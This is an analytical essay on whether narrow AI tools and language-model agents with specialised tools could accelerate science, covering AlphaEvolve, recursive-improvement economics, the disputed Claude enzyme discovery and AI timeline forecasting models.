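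Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now regularly use the system to design the next generation of TPUs, and that one of its circuit designs has gone into the silicon. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in its cache, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when storing data.

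Some outside companies report larger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The gains have also spread from computing into chemistry. Schrödinger made the models it uses to simulate molecules run and train about four times as fast, and one of its managers says this lets companies screen candidate molecules in days instead of months.

The company chose which successes to report and didn't say how many attempts failed. The size of a gain also depends on how good the old program was. Google's engineers had presumably already tuned Gemini's training carefully, which may be one reason AlphaEvolve saved only 1% there. More users can now look for such gains, because Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

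### Algorithms can accelerate while the economy does not

Better algorithms might improve AI, which might then find still better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which this loop would keep speeding up even if human labour and computing power did not grow. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computation developers need to train a model of a given ability.

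They also divide AI's abilities in two. Narrow capability is the ability to help improve algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to raise economic output. These terms describe abilities, not kinds of system, so a general model like Gemini can have plenty of narrow capability. Efficiency accelerates if

(effect of efficiency on further improvements) + (effect of narrow capability on further improvements) × (effect of efficiency on narrow capability) > 1

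Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change that results from a 1% change in the cause. The first is φ again, which is usually below 1. The other two multiply because they are successive steps in one loop.

Suppose the first term is 0.4 and the product is 0.7. The total is 1.1, so algorithms improve faster and faster. Broad capability doesn't appear in the condition at all, so this could happen even if AI remained poor at nursing, building houses or running clinical trials. (In an economy of many sectors that improve one another, the condition covers the whole network of links.)

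Broad capability can accelerate as well only if gains in efficiency keep improving it. If every 1% rise in efficiency weakened this effect by 0.2%, the relevant total would fall from 1.1 to 0.9, and broad capability would not accelerate. A shortage of data on messy practical work could weaken the effect in this way.

Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division between the two capabilities a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that computers can easily check, including much of mathematics and programming. It might spread further, for example if the search found an algorithm that could learn new tasks from very few examples.

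It is hard to argue that narrow tools will transform the economy on their own, whether or not their gains spread beyond algorithms and mathematics. If the gains stay within these fields, most of the economy will carry on as before. If they spread, they will probably also speed up the arrival of a general AI researcher, leaving less time for narrow tools to transform the economy first. In that case, forecasts could place general AI too late, even if narrow tools never transform science by themselves.

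### Growth spurts

A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI progress to have them, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. For example, training might need two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI might be able to improve only the second.

| Efficiency of the second process | Total computation needed | Overall efficiency | Gain from improving it by another 1% |
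|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| infinite | 50 | 2 | none |

If the second process needed no resources at all, overall efficiency would double only once. Further improvements to that process add almost nothing long before that point, so a loop that looked self-sustaining at the start no longer is. Progress speeds up again only if AI learns to improve the first process too.

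There can also be a limit on how much a process can improve. A kernel that already uses 50% of what the chip can theoretically do can at most double in speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where testing an idea takes few resources, as with making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes many, as with designing new architectures. AlphaEvolve's successes so far fit that pattern.

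*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows why a fixed set of tools can't keep AI research accelerating. In the paper's model, AI has to get more efficient at the tasks it already does and also take over more of the tasks that people do. If it only gets more efficient, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, and if it only takes over more tasks, the same amount of computation is spread over more and more work.

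Tools that did half of all AI research tasks infinitely well would raise research output about sixfold, using Tadepalli's central estimate of how well research tasks substitute for one another. That gain could not grow further until the tools took over more of the work.

He estimates that AI is taking over tasks more than fast enough, with a return of 3.45 against a minimum of 1, but that efficiency is improving only just fast enough, at 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The 3.45 estimate comes from the rising length of software and research tasks that general AI models can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This makes it poor evidence about narrow tools, because a chip-placement tool, for example, doesn't take over longer tasks as it improves.

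### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate of the loop's current strength. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks on one scale, and use these estimates:

- Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year while research inputs also triple, so doubling the inputs doubles efficiency.
- Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

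For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see how far AI is from this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

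The 9% figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and engineers' work is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But the return may be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

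The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With the same growth in inputs, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, which a return of 9% would exceed. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but it doesn't seem reasonable to conclude that it is far from becoming so.

These figures are weak evidence about narrow tools anyway, because the 9% comes from general coding agents that can write, run and debug programs across a whole project. Nobody has published a similar figure for tools like AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve. If efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress cuts training time by 1% about every three days, matching AlphaEvolve's saving.

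The research organisation Forethought is more optimistic about what happens later. Its *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) analyses each of three loops using r, the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
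| AI designs better chips | about 4, perhaps less near physical limits | about 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | above 1 | about 80% |

The estimate for chip design depends heavily on judgement. Forethought starts with an r of 5 for all research inputs and reduces it to 3 to count only human thinking. It then roughly doubles this because better chips also allow more capable models, and finally lowers it to 4 because easy discoveries run out. It gives software and chip design together a 75% chance of sustaining acceleration.

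The loop can be too weak today even if these estimates are right, because they assume that AI already does all of the relevant work. Once it does, doubling efficiency doubles the supply of AI researchers, and so doubles research effort. At a return of 9% per point, the same doubling currently raises research effort by only about half. Forethought's r values would not apply to narrow tools that leave most of the work to people. AlphaChip handles one step of chip design, so a 65% chance for a system that handles every step doesn't apply to it.

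### Experiments and parallel work

Even complete automation may not remove the need for computing power. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that a fixed supply of computing power would limit the number of experiments, and that training each new generation could take months. But it argues that both experiments and training could keep getting faster, because better algorithms have historically made them more efficient.

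This reply is a good argument for tools like AlphaEvolve. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computation for experiments makes up the rest, then in Benjamin Jones's model with θ at −1, making all the human work free would speed up research 2.25 times. Cutting the computation that each experiment needs to a quarter would have the same effect. A narrow tool that greatly reduced this computation could therefore speed up research as much as a general AI researcher that only replaced the staff, though a 1% saving is far smaller than the reduction required.

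Adding researchers also has limits. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams who discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would. A factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes no matter how many engineers it hired, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

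Trammell argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on a separate technology, which includes simulators and systems for coordinating AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions of explosive growth still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, or growth rises to a higher rate and stays there. Nobody yet knows which is most likely. AlphaEvolve has the same limit on a small scale. It can test many programs at once, but each round of changes builds on the scores from earlier rounds.

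Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on how long each round of the loop takes. Growth could be extremely fast even if every round takes a year, but it could become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds rapidly became shorter.

Google can use a faster kernel soon after AlphaEvolve finds it, but needs another training run to get a better Gemini that can propose the next one. A better chip must be manufactured before it can be used. Tools that shorten only the design stage don't remove these delays, so chip improvements may come slowly even if each one is large.

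## Language-model agents that use specialised tools

AlphaEvolve relies on an automatic test that scores every program it tries. Biologists and chemists rarely have such a test. They have to read the literature, decide what to try, run an experiment and interpret the result before they can start the next round. Developers have begun to give these steps to agents that are built on general language models and can run specialised tools.

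### How the hybrid works

A language model can get a prediction of a protein's shape from AlphaFold, a better system for that task, by writing a request in a format that other software recognises. That software runs AlphaFold and returns the result as text, which the language model uses to choose the next step. The model can order an experiment from a laboratory robot in the same way, though the result may take days. Developers often run several copies of the model with different instructions, so that one proposes hypotheses, another criticises them and a third analyses data.

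| Step | What the agent does | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | may narrow down a broad goal | set the goal |
| Reading | searches and summarises papers | check the claims that matter most |
| Forming a hypothesis | proposes and ranks ideas | decide which ideas to test |
| Predicting | calls specialised models and databases | build the tools and check their accuracy |
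| Experimenting | writes the protocol, sometimes for robots | do the work that robots can't |
| Interpreting | analyses the data and plans the next round | decide what to believe |

Jedlička argues that the scientist's role can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That describes the most automated projects, but in many others people also do all of the physical work.

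### Candidates and confirmed results

An agent's proposal is only a candidate until an experiment supports it. Even then, a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients.

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and scientists tested them on cells. Robin then analysed the results, proposed an experiment to find out how the best drug worked, and chose new candidates. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, had a strong effect on the cells. The project took about two and a half months. Nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps people with this disease.

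Google's Co-Scientist puts more work into choosing between hypotheses. Copies of Gemini propose ideas and argue for them in simulated debates. Each debate changes the ideas' ratings, as a chess game changes the players' ratings, and other copies refine the ideas that do well. Because a language model also judges the debates, a high rating doesn't show that an idea is true. Some of the system's ideas have passed experimental tests, though. Several existing drugs it proposed suppressed the growth of leukaemia cells at doses that doctors could give to patients.

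Co-Scientist's best-known result came from a question posed by José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent about a decade studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked the team's explanation first: the DNA uses tails from many different viruses. But *New Scientist* later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same team described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. The result still shows that an agent can propose a hypothesis worth testing, but the remaining step was much smaller than the decade of work suggests.

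Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific, analyses data that scientists already have. A run costs about $200 and lasts up to 12 hours. In that time, the system reads around 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Its agents share a summary of their findings so far, which helps them stay on the same project.

Outside scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79% of them accurate. The share was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those based on the literature, but only 58% for those that combined or interpreted findings. Early users estimated that a run did about six months of their own work. That estimate is probably too high, because a scientist still has to identify the wrong conclusions, and the interpretations are usually the hardest to check.

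A robot laboratory can test an agent's ideas directly. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment that used GPT-5 to reduce the cost of making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, and software rejected any design that the robots could not make. The robots made and measured the rest, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell to 40% below the previous best.

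This result is confirmed because the robots measured how much protein each mixture produced. But it covers only one protein, and people still handled ingredients and improved the protocols. The setup was much like AlphaEvolve's, with a laboratory in place of the automatic test. GPT-5 had a number to improve, so it needed to do little of the kind of interpretation that Kosmos often got wrong.

### What the tools add

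None of these projects shows how much of the success came from specialised tools and how much from the language model. To find out, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks with and without the tools.

The ChemCrow team made this kind of comparison by testing GPT-4 with and without 18 chemistry tools. Human chemists preferred the answers produced with the tools, especially on harder tasks. Without the tools, GPT-4 did well mainly on familiar problems, such as how to make a common painkiller. But when GPT-4 graded the answers, it rated those produced without tools higher, although they were fluent but often wrong. Agents that check one another's work can also overrate fluent but wrong answers.

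Tools make an even larger difference when the task is looking up facts. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genetic databases, averaged 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genetics questions, while ChatGPT without the databases averaged 0.12. The comparison isn't exact because the two systems used different OpenAI models.

Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models probably know more chemistry and genetics without tools. The tasks were also much shorter than a research project. The experiments show that tools can correct a language model's factual and technical errors, but they do not show how much sooner a laboratory with such an agent would make a discovery.

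### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that its model Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use some of them as laboratory tools and look for new ones in databases of DNA from microbes and viruses.

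Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why they used language models for the search. A conventional program starts with a known system, finds its relatives and sorts them by features that people chose in advance, so it misses anything unusual outside those features. Human experts can spot such oddities, but the databases hold billions of protein sequences and double every four years.

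Scientists asked Claude to look for interesting, undescribed reverse transcriptases. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They processed about 210 million tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost only $21,000, excluding the cost of training the model and running the laboratory.

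The agents narrowed the search to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found an unusual pattern of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for a known enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and wrote a report for the scientists. Anthropic named the enzyme and its surroundings ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

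Anthropic's scientists then tested part of the finding. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they first examined data that another group had published in 2022 from bacteria infected with one of the viruses, and found that the repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again found small RNAs. These results confirm that cells copy the repeats into RNA. They do not show that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs or that anyone could edit genes with it.

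Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same sequences. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says that the group identified and characterised them in 2022, which would mean it had worked on them for about four years without publishing. The group called them "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that contain them. Mestre considers them a type of retron, a known kind of system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and denies that they resemble CRISPR at all.

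He had also used Claude extensively, and says it had access to his draft thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as saying he cannot show that Anthropic took the work deliberately. He thinks Anthropic may have trained the model on information related to his research, but considers it more likely that people with prior knowledge directed the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic denied training on users' transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

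A third possibility is that Claude found the repeats independently. The DNA sequences were public, and separate groups often reach the same result. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they trace this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is good evidence that Claude didn't just recall a description of the system, but it doesn't rule out that earlier training made the pattern seem more interesting, or that the scientists chose a promising place to search.

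Anthropic could test these explanations by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his work. It could also publish the full instructions and the reports on all 20 candidates, so outsiders could see how often the agents' other choices were worth following up. If the discovery was independent, it shows that agents can find what experts find, and much faster. But if Mestre is right that the two systems are the same, people had made the discovery four years earlier, and other scientists benefit mainly because they can now read about it.

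The search also depended on human expertise. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a blog post quoted by Scripps News that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He added that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes and judged the agents' reports. However, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks it is a real change that the system received only a broad direction and had to identify for itself what was interesting.

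Sudre also says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist might need weeks to months for a search like this one. If using an agent for the search saved two months, and working out what ART does took another four years, the whole project would be about 4% shorter. Agents could repeat the search for hundreds of other enzyme families, but biologists would then have hundreds more patterns to investigate.

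### Good engineering and poor judgement

Research on AI itself is an easier setting for agents because they can run all of the experiments on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole project. They used the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have looked up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power to answer each question. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

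The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored best on originality, with 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents had proposed directions very close to those of the human authors. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented negative results as important despite having too little data to support them.

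The agents also used their resources badly. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of the six days and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Other AI systems gave them dozens of reviews and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of designing better experiments.

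The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) similarly reports that general-purpose AI struggles to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A scientist who read the same reviews might have started again with more data. Agents that can identify a mistake but not change course still need someone to direct them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviews are unreliable too. When NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But neither agent's paper was close to acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models,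 including Opus 5, and the results could soon be different.

Agents that do only the engineering can speed up research. In one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries account for a third of the cost of AI research. If that is right and engineering is half of the human work, agents that did the engineering for free would save a sixth of total spending. In Benjamin Jones's model with θ at −1, research would then go 1.44 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if researchers had to spend much of the saved time checking the agents' work.

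### Whether a hybrid counts as a tool

One view is that these systems are an early form of general AI. The same kind of language model reads biology papers, writes code and plans experiments, and a better model can improve all three in many fields at once. Jedlička thinks it is becoming harder to tell a tool from a collaborator or a discoverer. If this view is right, progress in hybrids is progress towards a general AI researcher, and a forecast of general AI should already include it.

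On the other view, hybrids remain tools as long as people choose the problems and decide which results to believe. Finkelstein describes them as very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Both the enzyme search and the NeurIPS experiment fit this description. Biologists chose where to search for enzymes and which finding to test, while the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to evaluate their own work and did so badly.

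Hybrids are not narrow tools by the tests used earlier, because they move from one step to the next themselves. They aren't general AI researchers either. Their successes can nevertheless be evidence for both routes, because the language model widens the automation share while the specialised tools raise performance on particular tasks. Suppose a project spends 10% of its budget on predictions, 30% on reading, coding and analysis, 40% on laboratory work and 20% on choosing problems and judging results. With θ at −1, making some of these tasks free has the following effects:

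| Tasks that become free | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predictions, through a specialised tool | 1.23 times |
| Reading, coding and analysis, through a language model | 2.04 times |
| Both | 2.78 times |

The specialised tool speeds up the project by 23% if the team has no language model, but by 36% if it already has one. The tool and the language model each increase the speedup from the other, so neither should be credited with the whole 2.78-fold gain. A fair test would compare four similar teams, with the tool alone, the language model alone, both, and neither.

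Laboratory work would still hold back a hybrid that could do everything else, as it would a general AI researcher. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, quoted by Scripps News, thinks robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. The Ginkgo laboratory could test thousands of mixtures because its robots repeated the same kind of reaction each time.

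When forecasting how soon science will speed up, how much work a hybrid of a language model and specialised tools leaves to people when the acceleration begins matters more than what the hybrid is called. If scientists directing hybrids made their field progress ten times as fast, forecasts that assume a general AI researcher must come first would put the acceleration too late for that field. But this wouldn't show that narrow tools alone could have caused it, because a general language model would have done much of the work.

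## How forecasting models would have to represent specialised tools

The best-known models of AI timelines don't represent narrow tools or individual sciences, such as chemistry, separately. They track the computation available for AI and use it to estimate how much human work AI can do. Changing their settings can't show whether narrow tools would transform science first, because the models don't include that possibility.

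### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. She estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, partly by comparing AI systems with the human brain, so forecasters call her model "biological anchors". She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford a large enough training run.

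The model in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and that the efficiency of algorithms does too. Forecasters multiply the two to get "effective compute", so halving the computation an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Together, the two trends double effective compute per dollar every 15 months. At constant spending, a system that needed a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training run would be about 12 years away.

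If a forecasting model assumes that chips and algorithms improve at a set rate, partial automation doesn't change that rate, even when an AI can do 90% of AI research. In such a model, narrow tools can't bring the forecast date forward, however good they are.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson kept the basic idea but made progress depend on research spending and on AI itself. His central quantity is the gap in effective compute between training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and training one that can do all of them. His best guess is a factor of 10,000. The first AI would need the equivalent of 10^32 operations using 2020 algorithms, and the second would need 10^36. The model fills in the percentages between these points.

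To count as doing a task, the AI must be profitable to use after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Developers must also have enough computing power to run all the copies the work requires.

In this model, partial automation speeds up further automation, because as AI takes over tasks in chip and software research, both fields advance faster and AI can take over the next tasks sooner. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about five years with AI's help and would take about 12 without it. Across many runs with different plausible settings, the median was about three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this with skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope can be continuous and still very steep.

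Davidson's median date for full automation is 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors, even though both use the same estimates of how much training AI requires. Partial automation explains only some of the difference. He also expects developers to spend more on the largest training runs, and he allows that running enormous numbers of weaker AIs could make up for some of their weaknesses.

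His model also includes bottlenecks. He calculates that if AI does half of the tasks in some kind of research, that research goes between two and eight times as fast. The lower figure applies when AI only matches people's output on each task, and the higher one when AI's output is unlimited. His calculation is equivalent to setting θ, which measures how strongly weak tasks hold back the rest, to −½ in Benjamin Jones's model. With Jones's value of −1, the upper limit would be four times as fast.

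Davidson says that AGI could be "many narrow AIs working together", and thinks his model fits that interpretation better than it fits a single system that can do everything. But he models AI's effect on research only for chips and software. Apart from AI's direct effect on the production of goods and services, productivity grows at a fixed rate, so a tool that made chemistry ten times as fast would not change the forecast.

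### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models investment much more fully. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, ordinary equipment, and research on hardware and software to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Investment produces effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, and the planner can invest some of the increase in AI.

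Three numbers determine how much work AI can do: the share of tasks it does at the start, the effective compute needed for full automation, and the size of the gap before that point in which automation takes place. Within the gap,

automated share = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (fraction of the gap crossed, on a logarithmic scale)

For example, suppose AI does 10% of tasks at the start, full automation takes 10^36 operations and the gap is a factor of 10,000. AI automates no more tasks until effective compute reaches 10^32. At 10^34, halfway on a logarithmic scale, AI can do 55% of tasks. Users can also get a given model to do somewhat harder tasks by using more computation when they run it.

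*GATE* leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, so it can't represent the effects of research in biology, chemistry or physics. In the model, partial automation helps hardware and software research by raising the output that funds it. A user can include a better drug or battery material only by treating it as a change in some other setting.

| Model | Main inputs | What triggers automation | Does partial automation speed up research? |
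|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | training requirement, algorithms, computing prices, spending | the largest affordable run meets the requirement | no |
| Davidson | the same, plus research spending, the size of the gap and bottlenecks | effective compute passes the level for each task, with enough left to run the AI | yes, in chips and software |
| *GATE* | investment, research on chips and software, the size of the gap, labour and equipment | effective compute passes the level for each task | yes, in chips and software, through higher output |

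### One scale for every task

All of these models put AI's abilities on one scale, set mostly by computation. Davidson's model and GATE also put the tasks in order of difficulty along that scale, so AI takes over easy tasks before hard ones. (Davidson does let AI research be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy.)

A forecasting model that uses a single scale to relate training computation to task difficulty can give dates that are too late for tasks with good data and too early for tasks without them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold with a modest amount of computation, which on such a scale would imply that it could do only easy work. Yet it far outperforms people at predicting protein structures, a task that would have looked extremely difficult. Meanwhile, far larger systems may still be unable to predict which drugs will damage people's livers, because nobody has collected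 the data.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson calls his model "one-dimensional" and lists features that make a task easier for AI than for people, such as plentiful training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, a lot to memorise, and mistakes that do little harm. He also notes that people have often found simple ways to automate large amounts of work. If AI's strengths are very uneven, it might do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. This possibility is his main reason for giving about a 40% chance that the transition takes more than five years.

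That adjustment makes the period of partial automation longer, but a model with a single percentage still can't show which sciences would benefit. Automating a fifth of all cognitive tasks could mean automating a fifth of the work in every field, which would modestly accelerate all of science. It could also mean automating nearly all of the work in a few fields and none elsewhere, which could transform those fields while leaving the rest unchanged.

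### Fields that speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) goes partway towards modelling fields separately. Its model contains several research sectors linked by spillovers, so research and automation in one sector can make research in another more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop, alongside an economic one in which progress raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

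An example with two fields, computing and chemistry, shows how the technological loop works. Suppose research effort is constant and each field has a feedback of 0.5 on itself, meaning that 1% more knowledge in the field raises its yearly output of new ideas by 0.5%. Alone, each field would slow down, because its knowledge would grow faster than its output of ideas. Suppose also that each field helps the other with a strength of 0.6:

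| | 1% more knowledge of computing | 1% more knowledge of chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on new ideas in computing | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Effect on new ideas in chemistry | +0.6% | +0.5% |

If knowledge in both fields rises by 1%, the yearly output of ideas in each rises by 1.1%. Output is growing faster than knowledge, so the growth rate increases. The factor of 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. In general, one finds it by looking for the ratio between the two fields' growth rates at which the table multiplies both by the same factor. Growth accelerates if that factor is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

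With a self-feedback of 0.5 in both fields, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.5 plus the square root of the product of the two cross-effects. Acceleration therefore requires that product to exceed 0.25.

| Computing's effect on chemistry | Chemistry's effect on computing | Product | Dominant eigenvalue | Growth with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.10 | accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | holds steady |
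| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.05 | accelerates |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | slows |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | slows |

In the last row, computing helps chemistry enormously but gets no help in return, so there is no feedback loop. On these numbers, knowledge of chemistry eventually grows five times as fast as knowledge of computing, but both growth rates decline towards zero because progress in computing is slowing down. Many scientific tools, including AlphaFold, may fit this description.

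The economic loop can make up for a small shortfall. If both cross-effects are 0.45, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.95. If progress in either field raises output, and the extra money spent on research adds 0.05 to every number in the table, the eigenvalue rises to 1.05. A field that contributes little to the economy would add much less, even if its discoveries were scientifically important.

Once the threshold is passed, the date of an explosion depends on how fast the fields are already growing as well as on the strength of the loop. With an eigenvalue of 1.1 and both fields growing at 1% a year, the growth rate would take 500 years to double and 1,000 years to become infinite. If both fields were instead tripling their knowledge every year, as one estimate suggests for the efficiency of AI algorithms, growth would become infinite in about nine years with the same eigenvalue.

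### The simulated singularity

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They found that fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years.

The two-field example suggests why 5% automation in the other sectors can be enough. The two cross-effects, multiplied together, have to exceed the product of the amounts by which each field's self-feedback falls short of 1. If both fields have self-feedback of 0.5, that product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If one field is at 0.95 instead, the product is only 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, and cross-effects of 0.16 in each direction are enough.

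Full automation could plausibly bring the self-feedback of software research close to 1. Better algorithms would then directly increase research effort, so, as Ord shows, λ (the exponent on effort) adds to φ (the self-feedback before full automation). If φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.65, full automation raises self-feedback from 0.3 to 0.95.

Narrow tools have a much smaller effect. If tools account for a fifth of the spending on software research, doubling their efficiency adds only about a fifth as much to the feedback, which rises to 0.43. The cross-effects would then have to be at least 0.53 in each direction instead of 0.16. A system that does all software research is also not a narrow tool, so the simulation is better evidence for general AI in one field combined with tools elsewhere than for the tool-driven route.

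In the paper, bottlenecks do not overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". This condition is hard for narrow tools to meet. As in a growth spurt, improving AI at a fixed set of tasks helps less and less, so the numbers in the feedback table shrink, and a loop that starts above the threshold can soon fall below it. AI has to keep taking over more tasks to prevent this, but each narrow tool keeps doing the same one.

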